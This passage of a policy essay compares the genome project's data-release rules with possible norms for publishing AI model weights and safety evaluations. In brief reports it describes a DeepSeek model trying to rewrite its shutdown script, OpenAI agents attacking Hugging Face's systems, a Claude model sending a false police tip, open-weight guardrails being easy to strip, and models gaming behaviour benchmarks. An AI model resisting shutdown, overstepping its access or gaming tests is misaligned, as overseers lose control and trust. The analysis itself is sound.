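Anyone can download and test published weights, so it would be obvious if a developer broke a promise to publish a named model. A stronger model that the company uses only internally is much harder to detect. Anthropic argues in its statement on open weights that "the most dangerous model may be one that is trained in secret". Anthropic was referring to a model built for the Chinese military, and it has a commercial interest in the debate, but the point applies to any developer.

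The genome centres could hide much less than AI developers can, because everyone knew roughly how long the genome was and who had claimed each region. Outsiders have no similar way to know which AI models ought to exist. Webster writes that China "apparently shares its best with everyone", and the "apparently" is needed because outsiders can compare only the models they know about.

The rule would also need to specify which event triggers the duty to release. If the duty began at a model's commercial launch, a company could avoid it by never launching the model and using it for its own research. If the duty began at the end of training, the company could decide that training had not ended. The Bermuda Principles dealt with a similar problem by covering unfinished assemblies over a fixed length. A training run also produces intermediate versions of the weights, but requiring companies to publish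 each one would expose the leader's work while still in progress.

Developers could register large training runs in advance, as the HGP's sequencing centres registered regions of the genome, and let inspectors compare the register with the developers' chip use. Inspectors would need access to private data centres in rival countries, which is more intrusive than anything the HGP needed. Without inspections, a duty to release weights would apply only to the models that companies chose to reveal.

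### Whether Chinese developers will keep releasing

Most of the best open models come from China, so a change in Chinese policy could end open release at the frontier. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models containing restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but foreigners could still use such models through websites, apps and other online services. The ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

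Companies had to start registering some transfers immediately. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual".

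Observers disagree about what will follow. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a think tank commentary from October, calls the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop open releases but is not doing so now. In August, Cheung and Wang had predicted a tiered system, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept in China.

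Webster thought in August that Beijing had not yet decided. He doubts that officials will change course out of fear of dissidents, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the strongest models need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that officials will come to see open models as a cyber threat to China.

The draft fits the tiered prediction best. It would treat online access more leniently than the transfer of a restricted model, which gives a company with a very advanced model a reason to sell access instead of publishing the weights. Chinese developers will probably keep releasing ordinary models, but their best models are a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

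### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The Bermuda delegates adopted their rule before Celera existed, which suggests that AI developers might also find it easier to agree early. A company that does not know whether it will be ahead or behind has to consider how a duty to release weights would affect it in either position. Once it is ahead, it knows that the duty would mostly help its competitors.

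Companies might still refuse, however early someone asks them. Suppose two firms have equal chances of winning a market. Without a release rule, the winner earns 100 and the loser nothing, so each expects 50. With the rule, both have the same model, compete on price and earn 30 each. Customers gain a good deal from the lower prices, but they are not parties to the agreement, and both firms would vote against the rule. A firm might prefer a guaranteed 30 if it expected to go bankrupt after losing, or if it feared what its rival would do with a monopoly. Any other firm would need to be paid at least 20 to agree, which again raises the question of who would pay. The funders attended the Bermuda meeting, and they wanted the data for the people who would use it.

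Much of this kind of uncertainty has also gone. Closed models have led AISI's tests of cyber skills since 2023, and the leading companies know they are ahead, though they may be less sure of their positions in a few years' time.

### What release does to the race

Early agreement might be undesirable even if it were possible. Bostrom expects openness to bring competitors closer together, because developers that shared the same methods would differ mainly in computing power and data. The leader could no longer pause without losing its lead. He imagines a developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe. On AISI's figures, six months would use up most or all of the best closed models' lead over open ones on cyber tasks, and other closed developers may be closer to the leader than open models are.

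Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem in mathematical form. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where:

score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

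If no team knows any capability, even its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and it now runs an extra risk of ε in those cases. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and cuts safety only enough to stay ahead of the second. Its safety is its lead divided by e, again capped at 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

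| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about capabilities, and lower enmity always reduces the risk. Publishing weights would reveal something about each team's capability, which counts against release in this model. It would also shrink the leader's lead. With enmity at e = 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster, and halving the lead to 0.3 raises that chance to 70%.

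But release might also reduce enmity, since the losers would share in the result. Bostrom makes this argument too, and thinks developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. If release halved both the lead and the enmity, the chance of disaster in the example would return to 40%. The outcome depends on which falls further, and nobody has measured either for AI companies. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, while real developers release new models every few months and can change their policies between models.

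Bostrom concludes that developers should share their goals and safety methods, but is more doubtful about code and scientific results. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of his paper, Krakovna (2016) also asked which aspects of AI research should be open. She noted that many people fear a small group gaining control of advanced AI and deciding its values. That fear is the best reason for wanting weights released in a race. Bostrom agrees that openness makes such a monopoly less likely, but judges that the loss of time for safety work matters more.

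### Free riders

A company that stayed out of an agreement could download everyone else's weights, improve them in private and sell the result. Celera did much the same with the HGP's data, but the HGP had no sales to lose. AI companies that published their weights would be subsidizing a competitor's research and losing sales to that competitor.

Developers who agreed to release their weights could not punish an outsider by excluding it, since the files would be public. A licence like the one Hubbard proposed for the genome data could require anyone who improved the weights to publish the improved version. That might work against a company that sold the new model openly, if the original developers could prove where it came from. It would do little against a company that used the model only internally.

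The signatories could also agree that the duty to release weights would begin only once every leading developer had joined. No company would then have to go first, but any of them could block the duty by refusing to join, and the leader would have the most reason to refuse. A new competitor could still appear after the duty took effect, as Celera did two years after Bermuda, and it would start with the signatories' best models for free.

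## When model weights could be released safely

The last premise of the argument from the genome race was that release does little harm and people can correct mistakes afterwards. That was mostly true of DNA sequence, but for model weights it depends on what the model can do. Many models are weak enough that publishing them adds almost nothing to what people can already download, so immediate release is probably fine for those. For the strongest models, developers would need a rule about when to publish, and one company with a similar model could defeat the rule by ignoring it.

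### Why mistakes are harder to correct

The National Research Council was willing to leave pathogen genomes online partly because misusing them took considerable skill. A capable AI model can supply some of that skill by explaining a procedure, working out why an attempt failed or, as in AISI's simulated network attacks, carrying out steps itself.

Developers of closed models limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running input and output filters on their servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model does not get the filters and can undo the training. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, a commentary on the Chinese developer's safety record, calls the guardrails on open-weight models "trivial to remove".

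A company can fix a fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but if it has published the weights, it can only offer a safer version and hope that people switch. Researchers adopted corrections to the human reference genome, however slowly, because they wanted an accurate sequence. Someone who uses a model to hack hospitals has no such reason to switch to a safer version. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people learned after its release could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributor eventually pulled it, but copies remained in circulation.

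The cost of running the largest models slows misuse somewhat. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China. At one byte per weight, the 2.8-terabyte file would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes servers full of expensive chips. A small criminal group would probably have to rent them from a cloud company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. The cost matters much less to a government or a rich criminal organisation, and it will fall as smaller models become as capable.

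A test on the day of release doesn't settle how dangerous a model will become, because people can later train it further or build better software around it. Its abilities may grow when the developer can no longer do anything about them. The privacy hazard in genomics took 12 years to appear, but a comparable surprise with AI models could come within months.

### What people gain from open weights

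Researchers outside the company can do safety work on open weights that they cannot do through a hosted service. They can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can also publish unflattering results without anyone's permission.

Open weights also protect users from suddenly losing a model. The US export controls of June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

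Users of open weights are only partly independent, because they keep the copy they have but rely on the developer for new versions. Meinhardt and colleagues expect the spread of Chinese open models to change which countries others rely on for technology. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 think tank brief, points out that Beijing's content rules apply to the developers of these models. It also cites tests in which the models were far easier to hijack than American ones.

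Open weights also help defenders. A bank can use an open model to look for weaknesses in confidential software without sending the code to another company. But an attacker can use the model the same way, and the bank benefits only if it finds and fixes the weaknesses first.

### Counting only the added risk

Supporters of open weights often argue that a release should count as dangerous only if it adds to what people can already do. Suppose the best downloadable model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, and a developer wants to publish one that solves 43%. The new model would make attackers slightly more capable at most. If it solved 70%, the developer would be responsible for a much larger increase in what attackers could do.

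This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it misses how small increases add up over a series. Ten releases that each add three percentage points would raise the score from 40% to 70%, and each developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

The best model already available for download is a fairer baseline than a closed model for judging how much risk a new open release adds, because nobody supervises the use of downloaded models. A closed model that millions of people already use may be more capable than the new one, but it has filters and a company that can ban abusive customers. Comparing the new model with it on ability alone understates the added risk.

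### Evidence from tests and filtering

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested them against both closed and open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests. The researchers assumed that a well-resourced attacker would retrain gpt-oss, so they retrained it themselves to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

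These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The test was much more demanding than asking an unmodified model harmful questions and counting the refusals. However, OpenAI chose the areas, the threshold and the amount of retraining, and a more determined attacker might make the model more dangerous. The conclusion also applied to a model well behind the best at the time, so we can infer little from it about the safety of publishing a frontier model.

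Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of such material. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool.

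The models in that study were tiny by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer more of what its developers removed. Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful assistant, but much of the knowledge needed for hacking is ordinary programming knowledge. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that Alibaba and Tencent have both recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models before releasing weights. If they succeed, the models may also become less useful to defenders looking for weaknesses.

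Tests of DeepSeek's models show how much the missing filters can matter. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in one test the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for anybody who downloads the weights. DeepSeek had already reported in *Nature* in 2025 that open models were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

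Known harm from open language models has been limited so far. Transformer's article on DeepSeek's V3.2 found few concrete cases of serious misuse of the company's models, apart from some reported cyberattacks, and concluded that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. This record is weak evidence about the risk from newer models, because the best open models are now only a few months behind closed ones at hacking.

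### Five possible rules

A shared rule could determine when a company publishes a model's weights based on time, the model's ability relative to other models, or a safety test. It could instead have companies share the weights only with approved users.

| Rule | When people get the weights | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | At launch | Anyone can check compliance | Attackers and defenders get the model together |
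| Fixed delay | A set time after launch | Defenders get a predictable head start | The date has nothing to do with the danger |
| Distance behind the frontier | Once the best model is ahead by a set amount | Defenders have stronger tools by then | Every model qualifies eventually if progress continues |
| Safety test with safeguards removed | After the model passes | The test measures the danger itself | Testers can miss a hazard or set the bar too low |
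| Controlled access | After someone approves each user | The developer knows who has the model | A single leak makes it public |

A fixed delay works badly when progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought large jumps in hacking ability. Under a six-month rule, their developers would have had to publish the weights of both in October, whether or not anyone had fixed the security flaws that such models can find.

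Controlled access would preserve much of the benefit to safety research, since a university team can study weights that the public cannot download. It would do little for a business that wants independence from its supplier, because the supplier would still decide who gets access. The NIH could tighten or relax access to its genetic data as its view of the risk changed, and a developer could do the same for new applicants, as long as no approved user had leaked the weights.

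A safety test is the only one of the five options that could keep a dangerous model unpublished indefinitely while allowing a harmless one to be released immediately. It is also the hardest to apply, because the developers would have to agree on the test, the pass mark and who decides. A distance rule avoids much of that disagreement because it relies on a calculation rather than a judgement.

### A distance rule worked through

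The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose developers agree that a company may publish a model's weights once the record is 14 points above that model's score, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. Then:

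wait in years = (model's score + 14 − current record) / points gained per year

A model scoring 169 has to wait until the record reaches 183. The record is 174, and at 14 points a year, the remaining nine points would take a little under eight months. The company could publish the weights in about July 2027.

| Model's score | Record needed | Wait at 14 points a year | Wait at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
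| 160 | 174 | None | None |
| 165 | 179 | 4.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 169 | 183 | 7.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 174 | 188 | 12 months | 6 months |

As the last column shows, faster progress shortens the wait. That might be acceptable if the gap is meant to let defenders use a much stronger model. But hospitals and water companies will not install repairs twice as fast just because AI companies have doubled their pace. The developers could therefore require both a 14-point gap and a minimum of, say, 12 months since launch.

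A single launch can also bring forward the release dates of all the models still waiting. Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points, which would have shortened each wait by about four months. Conversely, a leading company could delay its competitors' releases by keeping its best model private, since the record rises only when Epoch can score a new model.

The index is also too general to detect particular dangers. A model could be 14 points behind overall and still be the best in the world at designing toxins, because a company had trained it on chemistry. Developers could measure the gap separately in each area of risk and release the weights only once the model trails by enough in all of them. Even then, a model that trails an extremely dangerous leader by a year may be dangerous too, because the rule measures only the distance between them.

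The most serious problem is a developer who ignores the rule. If five companies agree to wait and a sixth immediately publishes a model that scores 169, anyone can download that level of ability. The other five then gain little safety by holding back their own models with that score, and they lose users every month they wait. They would have good reason to publish too, and could defend the decision by pointing out that it added almost no risk.

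A condition on releasing model weights requires every developer capable of building the dangerous model to comply, and a single breach cannot be undone. The Bermuda Principles instead imposed a duty to release, which can achieve much of its purpose even when some parties refuse to take part. Once one centre had posted a region of the genome, that region was public, and Celera could not reverse this by staying outside the agreement.

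Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives strong evidence against relying on it to decide which weights to restrict. Compute may be simpler to use than a capability score, because a company can count it before the model is finished, but better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that restricted only models above that figure would have let Anthropic publish those models' weights immediately.

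Kaplan adds that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high, so outsiders could not reliably check compliance with a compute rule without the company's records. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Compute could therefore help inspectors decide which companies to watch, even though it is a poor guide to which models are safe to release.

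### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy combines relative ability with a safety test. In a 12-page summary posted on its website on 3 December 2026, the company restates its commitment to open weights and sets out when it would withhold them. A model needs one approval for online use and another for publication, so DeepSeek can offer a model as a service without releasing its weights.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and does not use overall rankings, according to 赵 (2026), *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, in the Beijing News. Grading this way avoids the main fault of a general index. The tiers in the table come from 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, on the technology site Zhidongxi.

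| Tier | The model's standing in the risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the standard assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | After a red-line analysis, safety measures, a test without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Only if the red-line analysis also shows a documented safety margin |

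A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where people use a model, who might misuse it and what it enables them to do. Assessors ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, and it says it will consider releasing these models in stages.

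The L1 tier applies the argument about added risk and has the same weakness. The grade depends on what other companies have published, so a model that is L2 in March could become L1 in April because a less careful competitor has released something stronger. DeepSeek could then publish it without the red-line analysis, although the model would be as dangerous as before. The policy offers some protection against this. According to 程, assessors must record both a release's marginal and its cumulative contribution to risk, and DeepSeek will not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

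Outsiders will find it hard to tell how strict the L3 condition is. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and that DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases, which should help, but the final decision remains inside the company.

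By 4 December the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, and 观察者网 had to rely on copies saved by users. Its report gives no reason. DeepSeek may be revising the text, but the removal shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise made only to itself.

### One company's policy and an agreement among rivals

DeepSeek's policy is not a release norm, because it binds no other company. DeepSeek can interpret its conditions loosely or drop them when a competitor gets ahead. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Under an agreement, DeepSeek's competitors would have a reason to check its grades, because they would lose users if DeepSeek gave a model an overly generous L1 grade.

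AI companies have come closest to this with their general safety policies. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each company writes its own. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight governance, found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly.

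DeepSeek's rules could still be a useful starting point for an agreement. The red lines come from a published framework that other companies could adopt, and developers could appoint a joint panel to decide each model's tier. They would probably need to fix the L1 comparison to a particular model on a particular date. Otherwise, a company outside the agreement could lower everyone's standard by publishing first.

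### Antitrust protection in return for release

To get American companies to publish more, the Manhattan Institute proposes attaching a condition to the antitrust safe harbour that the leading laboratories have requested from Congress. The safe harbour would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without facing lawsuits for collusion. Under the proposal, any company that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed an independent risk evaluation.

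The proposal partly answers the question of who could make companies release anything, since Congress would be offering them something they already want. It would also help software developers plan. American open releases are currently voluntary and occasional, which the Manhattan Institute thinks is a main reason developers build on Chinese models. Combining a schedule with a safety test would require a company to publish a model, but only after the model passes.

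DeepSeek wants to publish its weights, so it has a reason to make its own test easy. But a company that earns money from closed models might prefer to fail, because failure would excuse it from releasing the weights. Independent evaluators would have to watch for companies that submitted an unnecessarily dangerous version or made little effort to fix one. Congress could reduce the incentive to fail by suspending the antitrust protection until one of the company's models passed.

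The value of the safe harbour is also uncertain. In the invented example, a company that published its weights after six months needed 24 in compensation for lost sales. If legal permission to cooperate is worth less than that, the company will do without the safe harbour. Companies could lose fewer sales by releasing "capable" models well short of their best, which would probably be safer too. Chinese developers would have no reason to follow the schedule or submit to the test, so the pact might produce more American open models without keeping any dangerous Chinese ones off the internet.

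### What export controls can do

Governments could use export law to impose a condition on release without companies' agreement. Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The June order applied to models on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could comply by switching them off. A company could not switch off a model whose weights were already on thousands of other people's machines.

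The order also shows how imprecise the tool is, since a rule about foreigners cut off Americans as well. Open weights would make this problem worse because anyone in the world can download them. A government cannot license a public release for allies and refuse it for everyone else. It can only allow or forbid the whole release, and only for companies within its reach. Washington could stop OpenAI from publishing a model, but not Z.ai. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights at all. It could probably deter large domestic companies from publishing, but people could still download foreign models.

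China's draft export rules of October 2026 would give the Chinese government similar power over its own developers. If both governments required models to be tested with their safeguards removed before allowing publication, the requirement would cover most of today's frontier developers, and the companies would not have to trust one another. But each government would judge its own country's models, and might be lenient with one it hoped the rest of the world would adopt.

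## What could be agreed about publishing evaluations

An agreement to publish evaluations would require less of AI companies than an agreement to publish weights. Publishing a test score doesn't give others a model they can use, and the leading developers already publish many of their results. But the effects of prompt publication would differ for an evaluation's results, its method and its test items.

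### Results, method and test items

A test of whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus might have 200 questions, which are the items. The method covers how the testers put the questions, what tools they gave the model, how many attempts they allowed and how they marked the answers. The result is the model's score, say 62% correct, and the company's judgement of how much that score matters.

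Publishing the items can spoil the test, because the questions and answers may end up in the text that developers use to train their models. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the 200 questions without having seen them, but its training text contained 50 of them with their answers. If it gets those 50 right and 60% of the rest, it scores 70%. The developer may not know this has happened. Publishing DNA sequence does not create this problem, because posting a contig does not change the genome.

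A developer can also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a kind of test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report benchmarks of how well-behaved their models are, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Publishing test items on dangerous subjects also shows readers which questions are worth asking. The best policy is probably to publish a few harmless examples and release the rest only after testers have replaced them.

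Outsiders need to know something about how a test was run to interpret its score. A model that solves a hacking task on 20% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so readers can learn very little from a score reported without the number of attempts. But a full account of how testers got the most out of a model could help someone misuse it.

Summary results carry much less of either risk. Any harm from publishing them falls mainly on the developer, because they can embarrass the company or show competitors how quickly it is progressing. The table shows how the argument from the genome race applies to each part.

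| Premise | Summary results | Method | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can demand release | Governments already do, in part | In outline | Nobody does now |
| Producers can live without selling it | Yes, though bad results may cost sales | Mostly | Less so, since a private test loses value once public |
| Others can check compliance | For launched models | Only by repeating the test | Yes, but contamination is hard to detect |
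| Release does little harm, and people can correct mistakes | Usually | Depends on the subject | No, because nobody can make the items secret again |

Summary results do better than model weights on all four premises. Checking compliance is the weakest point, because outsiders can see whether a launched model came with a report but not which tests the company left out of it.

### What developers publish now

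Developers usually publish a report called a system card when they launch a model. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, the day it gave a small group of partners access to the model, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July. It treated all three versions of the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. These reports are prompt when measured from launch, but OpenAI's staff could have been using the model for some time by then.

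Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover models it has not launched. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had an internal model it did not plan to release, and that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was grateful that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to, provided it was not leaving out the worst.

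The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed guidelines on what to publish about biological safety evaluations of AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information into three tiers.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, outline of the method, main findings, limitations, a sample question |
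| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed methods and analysis, fully specified threats |
| 3 | Those responsible for protecting against the risk | Exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, training data, private test sets |

The tiers roughly match the split between results, method and items. But the Forum lets a finding's tier depend on its content. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. This is reasonable for an unfixed weakness, but the public then learns least about the most worrying results, and the company decides when to limit publication. The Forum suggests that developers could share such weaknesses more widely after fixing them or after a preset time, such as 12 months.

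The brief also reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. That seems right, because describing a failed attempt reveals little and outsiders have good reason to check the claim. The tiers are guidelines without deadlines, so they are not yet a release norm.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, already requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they launch a frontier model. They must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, by default every three months. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used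 less computation than that, so the duty to publish at launch may not apply to them.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models, but publish only a summary, and only where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risk. In both places, officials receive information that the public does not.

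### Who may publish, redact or delay

Outsiders also test models, on terms they negotiate with each company. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR (2026) published its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol but noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies were privately trying to keep significant control at the time. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both companies still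 wanted strict limits on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four arrangements.

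| Evaluator and company | Who controls the report | What the company can remove | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR | Non-public information | METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether they affected its findings |
| New evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic signs it off | Anything, in effect | Applies while the evaluators learn how its models work |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what staff say |
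| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce | On request, intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and Stan reports that the company has the right to sign off new evaluators' reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. Under Transluce's terms, set out in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

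Redaction matters more in practice than a veto. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate and probably sincere, but readers had to trust METR's judgement.

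METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Competitors would surely like to know that figure, but Anthropic let METR publish it. This suggests that companies can tolerate releasing summary results even when those results reveal progress.

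Companies have also let evaluators publish unfavourable conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. After reading the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

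A company's summary can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. Only an outsider with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

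Companies also influence evaluators in ways that no contract records. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its AI agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the two evaluators changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after OpenAI commented, though they said they had left out nothing relevant beyond the cuts they identified. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested. METR also gave the companies a way to leave the exercise silently.

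An evaluator's right to publish is of little use if the company decides what the evaluator may see, and critics think OpenAI's version gives evaluators too little access. One researcher told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

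### How long disclosure takes

In July 2026 a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but according to Fortune, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The table compares that delay with others from 2026. Where a source gives only the month of an event, the table gives a range.

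| What became public | Start of the count | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
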